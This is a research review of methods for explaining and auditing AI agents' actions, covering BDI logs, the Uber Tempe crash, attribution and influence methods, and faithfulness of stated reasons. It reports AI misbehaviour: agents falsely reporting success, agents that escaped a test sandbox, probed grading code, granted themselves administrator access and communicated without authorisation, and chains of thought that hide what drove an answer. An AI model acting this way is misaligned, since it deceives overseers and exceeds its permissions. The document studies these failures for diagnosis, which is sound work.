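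If the estimate exceeds 0.5, the system interrupts the agent and prompts it to check whether its evidence supports its progress, whether any tool failed, and whether it used a substitute source that it should disclose. A similar check takes place before the final report is sent, and the agent then revises the report or keeps it. The system limits the number of rounds so the agent doesn't get stuck auditing itself.

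The researchers trained and tested the probe on 3,210 runs of three small open models, 940 of which ended in a false report. Its AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.83 to 0.84 for the best model judge. They tested the correction on two of the models. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended in a false report.

| Model | Instruction to the agent | Without MCAIR | With MCAIR |
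|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Don't give up easily | 57.9 | 18.4 |
| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9 | 19.3 |
| Gemma3-12B | Report failures and limits | 37.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Don't give up easily | 80.9 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6 | 16.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | Report failures and limits | 33.1 | 9.8 |

The rate fell by an average of 40.6 percentage points, from about 57% to 16%. Much of the benefit is available without a probe. Telling Qwen3-8B to report failures and limits, an instruction an airline could add the same day, cut its rate from 73.6% to 33.1%.

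The starting rates are high partly because the tasks that produced false reports were impossible to complete as instructed. In those tasks, Xu and colleagues had broken a tool, removed a file or supplied a decoy. Many of the accurate reports came from tasks where everything worked, so the probe may partly be detecting that a task has gone wrong rather than that the agent is about to misreport it. It is an open question whether the probe would detect an agent that stops reading after 41 of 100 files, as happened in OverclaimBench.

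At best, the correction replaces a false claim of success with an honest report of failure, which someone at the airline still has to act on. The method also needs access to the model's activations. A company that rents its model usually doesn't have that access, so only the model's developer could run the method on the booking agent.

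## Answering "why" from goals, plans and system components

Once the records show that a system took an action, explaining why is easiest when its decisions pass through parts that a person can name, such as goals, rules, a planner or a braking module. Engineers build many robots and vehicles this way. Language models mostly don't work like this, although the software around them often includes some fixed rules.

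### Reading a reason off the log

Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are programs that explicitly store their reasons for acting. ("Agent" here doesn't imply a language model.) A BDI agent's beliefs are stored statements about itself and its surroundings, its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is actively pursuing. Dennis and colleagues point out that the beliefs may be incomplete or wrong.

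A programmer usually writes a library of plans in advance. In Wang and colleagues' version, each plan has a trigger (an event such as a new belief), a context condition (what the agent must believe for the plan to apply) and a body (the steps to take). When an event matches a plan's trigger and the agent's beliefs satisfy the context condition, the agent adopts the plan. A log of these matches therefore records why the agent adopted each plan.

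Luckcuck and colleagues' rover in the waste store, which went to waypoint C instead of B, is an example. A simplified log of that decision might contain these entries:

1. Goal: take a radiation reading at every waypoint.
2. Intention: drive from A to B.
3. New belief, from the sensors: there is an obstacle between A and B.
4. Plan adopted: when an obstacle appears on the route (trigger), and another waypoint is reachable (context condition), abandon this leg and drive to the other waypoint (body).
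5. New intention: drive to C.

To answer "why did you go to C?", a program works backwards from the last entry. The plan in entry 4 produced the intention to drive to C. The belief in entry 3 triggered that plan while the rover was pursuing the goal in entry 1. The answer is that the rover went to C because it had detected an obstacle on the way to B, must not hit obstacles, and still had readings to take.

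The program reads the entries that determined the action, so if the log is accurate, its explanation of the choice of plan is faithful.

The same design can explain why the rover would refuse an instruction. If an inspector asks why it can't go to waypoint X, the explaining program has the agent try the instruction as a dry run and reports the condition that blocks it, in this case that X is closer to a waste drum than the rules allow. An investigator could also use a dry run after an incident, by deleting the belief about the obstacle and checking that the rover then chooses B. This would resemble the altered reruns that Debrief used on its simulated pilot. Luckcuck and colleagues expect agents to need some modification to support dry runs.

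### Why this and not that

Even a small decision can have many reasons behind it. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) gives the example of an agent that fetches coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen if it has its own staff card or a colleague's, get better coffee from Ann's office if she is there, or buy good coffee at a shop. These options form a tree, with the goal of getting coffee at the top and individual actions at the bottom.

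Suppose an agent picks up its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee, and someone asks why it picked up its own card. The method builds a full answer, in six parts, from the goals above that action in the goal tree, the beliefs that made the action possible or ruled out alternatives, and the agent's "valuings", which are its preferences among the available options. *Why Bad Coffee?*, by Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, had introduced valuings into BDI explanations earlier.

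| Reason | Type | Does it explain why the agent didn't take a colleague's card? |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted coffee from the kitchen | Desire | No, either card would serve |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No, this holds for either card |
| Ann wasn't in her office | Belief | No, this only rules out office coffee |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No, this doesn't bear on which card to use |
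| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |

Suppose someone asks a contrastive question, such as "why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?" The answer is in effect the difference between the explanation for what the agent did and the explanation for what it might have done. Winikoff's program finds the point in the tree where the two options diverge. It drops the goals and conditions above that point because both options share them. It also drops the conditions for earlier actions, on the assumption that the questioner didn't find those surprising. Only the last two rows of the table remain.

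How much shorter the answer gets depends on the alternative. If the question were "why did you take your own card instead of going to the shop?", the answer under the same rules would still include all six reasons, because those options branch at the top of the tree. On average, though, contrastive answers are much shorter. Winikoff compared full and contrastive answers on 1,000 randomly generated trees of at least 20 nodes. Once the full explanation had more than about ten parts, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly the same.

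If the questioner leaves the alternative unsaid, the program considers every action that could have started a different branch, and keeps a reason if it helps to explain the choice over any of them. This is safer than guessing a single alternative, but the answer is longer. A wrong guess can remove the very fact the person needed. In one of Winikoff's test scenarios, a robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive answer explained why it hadn't tossed the pancake in the air. That answer left out the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. (People's ratings of contrastive answers varied between scenarios, perhaps partly for this reason.)

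In *Ex-Plan*, Davies and Esfandiari apply the same kind of question to a recorded run. Given an event and an alternative, their method reconstructs the decision from the agent's execution trace and from the triggers and context conditions of its plans.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

A plan can look wrong to someone who has different information about the task. In that case it may help more to supply the missing fact than to go through the system's reasoning. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, illustrate this with Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, which has to carry a block from one place to another. Its plan has four steps:

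1. Pick up the block.
2. Tuck in the arm.
3. Move to the other place.
4. Put down the block.

A person watching may see no need for step 2 because they don't know that the robot may topple over unless it tucks its arm and lowers its torso before it moves.

The robot and the person each have a model of the task, which lists the available actions with their requirements, effects and costs. If each step costs 1, the robot's plan costs 4. In the person's model, a plan without tucking the arm costs only 3, so the robot seems to have wasted a step. The explanation corrects the person's model by adding that moving requires a tucked arm. The lowest-cost plan in the corrected model also costs 4, so the robot's plan no longer looks wasteful. An explanation is complete when C(π, M′) = C*(M′), where C(π, M′) is the cost of the robot's plan π in the person's corrected model M′, and C*(M′) is the lowest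 cost of any plan in that model.

The two models differ in three places. The person also doesn't know that moving requires a lowered torso, or that tucking the arm lowers it. A list of every difference would be very long for a large task, so Chakraborti and colleagues' program searches for the smallest set of corrections that makes the robot's plan optimal in the person's model, which here is a single fact.

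Such a short explanation can stop working later. If the person then learns that moving requires a lowered torso, but still doesn't know that tucking lowers it, the plan will seem to be missing a step. To prevent this, the program can search for an explanation that stays complete whatever else the person learns about the robot's model. For Fetch, adding that tucking also lowers the torso would be enough.

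This method assumes that the robot already has the person's model, in the same format as its own, and that the person can work out the optimal plan as well as the robot can. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) drops the assumption that the robot knows the person's model. Instead, the robot proposes an explanation, the person responds, and the robot uses the response to improve its estimate of what the person knows. The book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) keeps the original definition, under which an explanation succeeds if the robot's plan is optimal in the person's updated model.

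A more serious limit, particularly after an accident, is that every correction must agree with the robot's model. If that model is wrong, the explanation passes the mistake on to the person. The method also shows only that a plan was a good way to reach a goal, not that the system should have pursued that goal.

### What Uber's software did in Tempe

The Uber crash that inspired Dazeley and colleagues' example happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of 18 March 2018. A Volvo test car running Uber's experimental driving software, with a human operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), traces the failure from one part of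 the software to the next. The table condenses the report's timeline.

| Seconds before impact | The software classified her as | Path it predicted for her | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane and stationary by turns | None |
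| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency recognised, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert, and plan to slow gradually |

The software used an object's class and earlier positions to predict where it would go. It predicted, for example, that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. But whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded that object's earlier positions, and it treated unknown objects as stationary.

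The sensors tracked the woman until the crash as she walked across the road. But each time the system reclassified her, it lost the evidence that she was moving sideways. The path predictor therefore treated her as a series of new objects, either standing still or travelling along the next lane, and rated none of them likely to cross in front of the car.

Classifying her as a pedestrian would have helped only if the software had kept that classification. It didn't expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, but it could predict a crossing from the speed of someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian.

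### Why the car braked so late

The software predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding it would already have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. The software could decelerate the car at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and another limit controlled how abruptly the braking could increase. When a situation called for more than this, the software held back braking for one second, a feature called action suppression. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. During that second the software could check the hazard or look for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software didn't alert the operator that the pause had begun.

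After the pause, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision, not merely to make the impact less severe. It therefore sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software had reported no faults during the trip, so it behaved as Uber had designed it to.

The late prediction probably mattered more than the pause. A rough calculation from the logged speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at 30 to 35 mph if it had braked as hard as Uber's limits allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber also ran the crash data through a later version of its software, which keeps an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, this version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking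 more than 4 seconds before it. Uber had made many other changes by then, so the simulation can't show how much any one change helped.

The car also had Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the braking system could not prioritize between conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed the sensors worked perfectly, its standard system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed below 10 mph in the other three.

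### The operator's part and the company's part

The operator was watching a television show on a phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact, looked up again about 1 second before it, and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and respond in time to prevent the crash.

She told investigators that just before the crash she had been using the tablet through which operators communicate with the driving software. But the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it for the last 19 minutes of the trip, and the streaming service's records showed that the video had been playing.

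Uber had made it more likely that an inattentive operator would go unnoticed. About five months earlier, it had gone from two operators in each car to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Uber had no safety division and no corporate safety plan. It also had reason to expect people to cross away from crosswalks, because its operator training covered that and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

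The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against their inattention, the woman's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. It did not list the software as a separate cause. The NTSB expected an experimental system to make mistakes, and criticised Uber for not protecting people from them.

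This ranking suits an agency that makes safety recommendations to companies and governments. A developer trying to prevent another such crash would probably rank the discarded positions near the top. Both can accept the same timeline and disagree only about which causes to emphasise.

### Where the trace stops

Winikoff proposes giving each component of a system its own recorder and its own explaining program, with a single interface that passes each follow-up question to the right component. For the Tempe crash, the first question would be why the car didn't brake earlier. The answer is that the software hadn't predicted a collision, because it predicted that the pedestrian would stand still or move along the next lane. It made that prediction because its classification of her kept changing, and each change erased the record of her earlier positions.

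The NTSB connects the software's failure to recognise her as a pedestrian with the lack of a crosswalk. It also found that the software could identify pedestrians but did not allow for them crossing in such places. Neither finding explains why the classification kept changing, so that she registered as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle soon afterwards.

The rover's explanation has the same gap. Luckcuck and colleagues keep machine learning out of the rover's main decisions and use it only for narrower jobs such as classifying images. If the image classifier mistook a shadow for an obstacle, the log would show no error, and the explanation would faithfully report a decision based on a false belief. Storing the image with the belief lets an operator discover the mistake, but explaining why the classifier made it requires methods for attribution inside learned models.

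Mathematical proof doesn't close this gap either. Dennis and colleagues use software that explores every possible run of an agent's program to check that the agent never deliberately chooses an option it believes is unsafe. They prove □B¬bad, where □ means "at every future moment", B means "the agent believes" and ¬ means "not". This is much easier to prove than □¬bad, which means that nothing bad ever happens, because it doesn't require a model of the whole world. They state that the guarantee covers the agent's decisions and not their effects. Uber's software wasn't a BDI agent, but until 1.2 seconds before the impact it would have met a similar standard, because it wasn't steering towards anything it predicted it would hit.

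A trace also doesn't show why the designers chose the rules. The car's log could show that the one-second pause began, but the NTSB had to learn from the company that Uber added it for fear of false alarms.

Some systems have no named beliefs or goals to read. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) describes a way to estimate the desires and intentions of such opaque agents, so that people can still ask what an agent intends to do, how, and why. These estimates are hypotheses, whereas the rover's belief about the obstacle is a log entry that helped select its next move. The airline's agent falls between the two. It might write "neither traveller will fly" just before it cancels the booking. That looks like a belief, but no rule connects it to the cancellation, and only a test could show whether it affected the cancellation.

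## Tracing an action to the data and training behind it

A language model computes with billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read a reason from them the way an engineer can from the rover's log. An analyst has to estimate what led to the cancellation, usually by working out how the agent would have behaved if something had been different.

An agent's action could come from the text in front of it at the time, the documents its model learned from, or a habit that training rewarded. The text is the easiest to examine because the trace contains it. The documents may number in the millions, and usually only the developer has them. A habit such as finishing requests instead of asking about them may not come from any particular document.

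### Removing one item at a time

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in a tool call gives the probability of the whole call. In leave-one-out attribution, an analyst computes this probability with the full context, deletes one item, and computes it again. The item's score is ln p(full) − ln p(without the item), so a high score means the action becomes much less likely without that item. The table shows these scores for the cancellation, using invented numbers.

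| Deleted from the context | Probability of cancelling both seats | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.80 | |
| The sentence about the other traveller's illness | 0.10 | 2.08 |
| The instruction to close open requests by morning | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| The baggage rules | 0.80 | 0 |

In this example, the news of the illness mattered most, the instruction mattered somewhat, and the baggage rules did not matter at all. The influence of the illness would worry the airline's lawyers because it is health data.

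Like Debrief's altered reruns, this method can miss a cause that has a duplicate. Suppose the booking number is in both the passenger's message and the booking record. Deleting it from only one of them might lower the probability that the agent writes the right number from 0.99 to 0.98, a score of 0.01. Deleting it from both might lower the probability to 0.001, a score of 6.9.

Leave-one-out is also slow, because the model has to process the history again for every item, and it requires a model that reports the probability of a given action. A company that rents its model from a provider may not have one that does.

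### Which policy, and where the booking number came from

A single score for each item also hides the several decisions involved in one action. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore starts from an auditor's question, since different questions about the same tool call can have different answers. If the airline asks which policy the cancellation was based on, the answer should be a line in the agent's instructions, perhaps one that allows cancellation when a traveller falls ill. If it asks where the booking number came from, the answer should be the passenger's message or the lookup that first returned the number.

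Their method uses small open models in place of the model that acted. It works as follows:

1. The auditor asks a question in ordinary language.
2. A template turns the question and the action into an alternative action that lacks the part in question. For the booking number, the alternative is to proceed without committing to that number.
3. A small model reads the history and then both actions, labelled A and B. The program measures how much more strongly the model favours the real action, swaps the labels, measures again, and averages the two results.
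4. For each token i in the history, the program calculates how much this preference would shift if the numbers representing the token changed slightly. The size of this gradient is the token's first score, aᵢ.
5. The program reweights that score by relevance to the question: wᵢ = aᵢ × exp(Rᵢ/τ). Rᵢ measures how similar the token is to the main words of the question, and a smaller τ makes relevance count for more.
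6. It adds up the scores within each step of the history, divides by the square root of the number of tokens so that long steps don't win on length alone, and ranks the steps.

The reweighting can change which token ranks higher. With τ at 0.1, a token with a gradient score of 3 and a relevance of 0.1 ends up at 3 × e¹, or about 8, while a token with a gradient score of 1 and a relevance of 0.3 ends up at e³, or about 20. This helps because gradient scores are often high for formatting and other generic text that affects the model's choice but has little to do with the question.

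The full system runs three small models. If all three identify the same source, the system accepts that answer. Otherwise, another small model chooses among their top candidates.

### How well it finds the source

Liu and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,396 questions about simulated agent runs, each with one correct source, and tested the system on 1,041 of them. It found the source 64.5% of the time. The best commercial model they tested, Claude Sonnet 4.6, since replaced by newer models, found it 60.4% of the time when given the whole history and the question. Accuracy varied widely between kinds of question.

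| Kind of question | Example from the booking case | Small models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy behind an action | Which rule allowed the cancellation? | 85.9% | 54.3% |
| Origin of a value | Where did the booking number come from? | 36.5% | 67.7% |
| Effect of an earlier failure | Which error led to the loss of both seats? | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Origin of unsafe behaviour | Which text led the agent to refund a stranger? | 94.8% | 98.8% |

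So the system is good at answering the airline's policy question but poor at answering its question about the booking number. In 73.3% of its errors about where a value came from, it chose a later mention of the value. In one run, a tool first returned a ZIP code at step 12, but the system picked step 17, where the agent reused it. The airline would probably do better to search the trace for the first appearance of something like a booking number.

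The new method mainly saves computation. To rank the steps, one small model makes two forward passes (readings of the text) and one backward pass, which computes the gradients for every token at once. Leave-one-out needed about 41 forward passes on average, and another deletion method needed 64. The ranking took 60 to 66% less time than the fastest of these alternatives, but it wasn't always more accurate. With one of the three small models, the new method ranked the correct source first 38% of the time, compared with 45% for leave-one-out, although it placed the correct source in its top three more often.

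Liu and colleagues also checked that the ranking depends on the question by asking a different question while keeping the run and the action the same. On a scale where 1 means always ranked first, the original source's score fell from 0.67 to 0.36, while the correct source for the new question scored 0.70.

### A source in the trace may not be a cause

Liu and colleagues state that the method traces the visible history, not the internal computation of the model that acted. The small models never took part in the conversation they analyse. In a comparison on runs where the acting model was open, some small models ranked the sources better than the acting model did, even though they often chose different actions. This is useful for an airline that rents its model, but it also suggests that the ranking mostly reflects how information moves through the text, which any competent reader could follow.

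The correct answers have the same limitation. A language model proposed them and people checked them, both by reading the traces, so a high score means agreement with careful readers. In 17.6% of cases, at least one reviewer questioned the step named as the source because another step was also plausible. The reviewers settled these cases by discussion.

Suppose the system identifies the line about illness as the policy behind the cancellation. The agent might still have cancelled without that line. To find out, the airline would have to run the agent again with the line removed, which is a form of resampling.

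### Feature attribution across many runs

Older attribution methods such as SHAP and LIME were designed to explain single predictions, by scoring how much each feature of an input pushed a model towards its output. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) first applies them to classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other jobs. The scores were fairly stable. When the researchers altered the inputs slightly, the new word rankings had a correlation with the original ones of 0.86 for a simple model and 0.61 for a neural network.

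They then turned to agents, including one that handled 50 simulated airline requests. A language model read each trace and flagged violations of six rules, such as choosing a suitable tool or keeping a consistent picture of the situation. It flagged inconsistencies in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. For example, an agent might keep using an old booking detail after changing it.

To apply SHAP, Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to its six flags and trained a simple model to predict success from them. SHAP ranked the agent's fit with the customer's intent first and consistency second. This ranking shows which flags help to predict failure across many runs, but the airline can't use it to find which step went wrong on a particular night. The flagged traces were much more useful for that.

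The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that attribution methods can't reliably diagnose failures in an agent's run. It applied SHAP to a summary of each run that left out the order of the steps, not to the agent's own choices. The sample was also small. The percentages match 10 of 19 failed runs and 6 of 31 successful ones, but elsewhere the paper counts 22 failures and 28 successes.

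### Estimating the influence of training documents

If nothing in the trace explains why the agent took "fallen ill" to mean that nobody would fly, the explanation may lie in what its model learned. The direct test would be to retrain the model without a given document and see whether its reading changes. Nobody can do that for every document, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions:

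I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here z is a training document, z′ is the output to explain, and L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. The gradient ∇L(z) shows how the model's parameters would have to change to predict the document better, and ∇L(z′) does the same for the output. If the two changes are similar, the document gets a high score. H⁻¹ corrects for the loss being much more sensitive to some changes than to others.

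H has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is far too large to compute for a language model. K-FAC, a widely used approximation, represents each layer's part of H separately, as a combination of two much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the parameters would lower the loss, which is rarely true of language models.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested K-FAC and two other approximations against actual retraining. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same text without the sentences that supported certain facts. For facts that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence scores ranked the missing sentences highly. With the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences supported the fact, and for a model trained on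 Wikipedia only 26% did. The results for grammar ranged from 30% to 86%, depending on the construction.

Many of the other highly ranked sentences were only loosely relevant. For facts such as "Paris is the capital of France", K-FAC's ten highest-ranked Wikipedia sentences mentioned both names in only 19% of cases and just one of them in 66%. The methods are better at finding sentences on the same topic than sentences that support the fact.

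The retraining also showed that knowledge is spread widely across the training data. Removing every sentence that Sindlinger and colleagues had linked to a fact lowered accuracy on such facts by only three to four percentage points, from about 20%. Some of the model's correct answers were probably guesses from related material, so it may not be possible to trace an answer to a small set of documents.

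These models were small, trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and larger ones may not be easier to trace. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, where documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30 to 55% of cases. They warn that influence scores could lead to unwarranted blame.

### Why repetition hides the evidence, and a partial remedy

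In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) investigated why such methods fail. They taught a 4-billion-parameter model invented facts, such as the value a made-up function always returns, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. They then measured each method's recall, the share of those documents it ranked at the top.

When one document taught each fact, a method called TRAK had a recall of about 0.9, and a refined version of K-FAC had 0.70. When 50 differently worded documents taught each fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and the refined K-FAC's fell to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the test question made both methods perform worse. A simple search for matching words did well throughout, helped by the functions' distinctive names.

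Yu and colleagues traced much of the problem to the usual loss, whose gradient gives less weight to tokens the model has learned to predict well. If the model predicts a token with probability p, the gradient for that token contains the factor 1 − p. A well-learned token that states the fact (p = 0.99) therefore gets a factor of 0.01, while a token the model is unsure of (p = 0.5) gets 0.5. Averaging over the whole document further reduces the contribution of the tokens that state the fact.

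To fix this, they use a different loss, the negative log-odds −ln[p/(1 − p)], whose gradient lacks that factor, and count only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one test with 50 documents per fact, the new loss alone raised a simple method's recall from 0.01 to 0.35, and the two changes together raised it to 1.00. Across several methods, recall rose by 35 to 72 percentage points. The new loss also helped on an existing benchmark that checks the rankings by retraining.

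This is a large improvement, but it was shown on facts that can be stated in a few tokens. A tendency to complete requests without asking is probably spread over thousands of examples with no telltale words in common.

### Tracing a choice to past episodes

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts to get higher scores. Developers use this method for robots and for agents built on language models. It makes tracing an action to its training data harder because the system produces that data itself. For example, an early crash changes how a self-driving car drives, which changes the data it collects next.

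*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) avoids estimation by using a very simple learner, a simulated car that keeps a table with a value for every combination of situation and action. In each situation, the car always picks the action with the highest value. Each experience changes one entry in the table, and the training log records every change. The researchers can therefore leave out an experience, replay the rest of the log in order, and see exactly how the table would differ.

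At one junction, the car steered left and braked instead of driving straight on with the throttle open. The method traced this to training episode 435, in which driving straight on from the same situation had taken the car off the road. The table shows how much the car preferred steering left.

| Training log replayed | Preference for steering left and braking |
|---|---|
| Complete | 6.14 |
| With episode 435's road departure, but without its penalty | 0.48 |
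| Without the road departure | −1.49 |

Without that one experience, the car would have continued straight. Most of the difference came from the penalty, but the departure also counted against driving straight because it ended the episode, preventing any later rewards.

Irfan and colleagues examined 47 such decisions. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences, or only their penalties, made the car choose the alternative they had asked about. The median group contained one experience. Removing the same number of unrelated bad experiences never changed the choice.

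The replay is exact but limited, because it keeps everything the car did after episode 435. A car that hadn't left the road in that episode would have explored differently afterward. For this reason, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) includes both when an experience occurs and the learner's state at that moment in the causal question. A language model also has no table of values, so nobody can replay its training with so little computation.

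For larger systems, *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares gradients, much as influence functions do, but only within one round of training. The paper applies this method to driving and walking simulations and to a language model trained on human feedback. *BXRL* (2026) points out that the method misses cases where an update in one round leads the agent to collect better data in later rounds. The method could show which recent episodes strengthened an action, but not how a habit began.

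### What OpenAI found in its models' training

The most detailed public attempt to trace an agent's misconduct to habits from training comes from OpenAI. In July 2026, during tests of hacking ability, agents running on its models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They did this without being told to, in search of the answers to their test tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the company searched old training and test runs for the origins of this behaviour. The company used language models to review the agents' actions, outputs and chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts).

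OpenAI found that two behaviours increased during a training run that contributed to the main model involved. One was probing, such as searching for hidden files or grading code and testing the limits of the tools provided. The other was unauthorised communication between agents that were supposed to work separately. According to OpenAI's technical report, the overall rate of such communication stayed roughly flat, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

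Training had rewarded some of this behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Another agent had to give a post a particular time stamp, which the interface didn't allow. The agent gave itself administrator access, changed the time and was also rewarded.

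OpenAI explains the communication differently. It had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and it believes they generalised this behaviour to tasks where the tool was switched off. If so, OpenAI had good reasons to reward the habit in training, but the habit did harm in those tasks.

### The role of unsolved tasks

No OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the hacking test, and some may be impossible. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to exchange information with agents working on other tasks, according to Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. By these figures, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

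Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board. OpenAI concludes that its agents rarely gave up and turned to increasingly improper methods as they spent longer on a task. The booking agent might have a milder form of the same habit. If its developer's training rewarded closing requests but not asking sensible questions, the agent would have learned to close requests even when it should have asked.

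### How far this shows cause

The evidence suggests but does not establish that training caused the behaviour. Probing became more common during training, some of it earned rewards, and the resulting model later probed its surroundings in the test. But other things also changed during training, including the model's general ability, and a more able model might probe more regardless of the rewards. A stronger test would be to train a second copy of the model without rewarding the probing and compare the two, as Sindlinger and colleagues did with facts in much smaller models. OpenAI describes no such comparison, and says only that the reinforced probing "may have contributed" to the model's use of similar techniques in the test.

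Hindsight is also a problem because OpenAI tuned its review to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. This makes the review better at detecting that behaviour, but less likely to find a cause that nobody suspected.

Outsiders have checked what the agents did more than the explanation of how training led to it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The training runs had begun in May and June.

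OpenAI has better causal evidence about the test conditions, because it could change them and observe the result. After the incident, it built an evaluation that measures how readily a model breaks into infrastructure during these hacking tasks. That tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions that ChatGPT normally uses. The tendency may well have come from training, but the agents' instructions and surroundings strongly affected whether they acted on it. An airline that can't retrain its rented model can run the same kind of experiment by adding an instruction to ask before cancelling and counting how often the agent still cancels without asking.

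## Testing whether the stated reasons were the real ones

An agent can report its actions accurately and still be wrong about why it took them, as people often are. Just before it cancelled the booking, the airline's agent may have written "neither traveller will fly". The airline would like to know whether that stated reason caused the cancellation.

### People's accounts of their own reasons

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but shoppers picked the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave a pair's position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied it when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly cause it, much as an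 onlooker would.

The false account is even easier to spot in choice blindness experiments. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants missed about three quarters of the swaps. Many then explained the choice they hadn't made, and some cited details, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

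Psychologists call such sincere but false accounts confabulation. The researchers picked situations likely to fool people, so these experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons. They do offer a way to test a person's stated reasons, which is to change a suspected cause, see whether behaviour changes, and check whether the person's account mentions that cause.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

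Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) applied this method to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one test, they made (A) the right answer to every example question in the prompt. Cues like this biased models towards wrong answers, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported such answers, and only one mentioned the cue.

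Models trained to reason at length are somewhat better at disclosing what influenced their answers. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested this by putting hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time.

Both studies show that a chain of thought can leave out a cause, but they don't show that the reasons it does contain have no effect. To test that, researchers have to alter the reasoning itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this with three open models, inserting hints into their reasoning and comparing 30,000 of the resulting responses with 15,000 ordinary ones. The inserted text influenced the answers, but the models' responses didn't acknowledge it.

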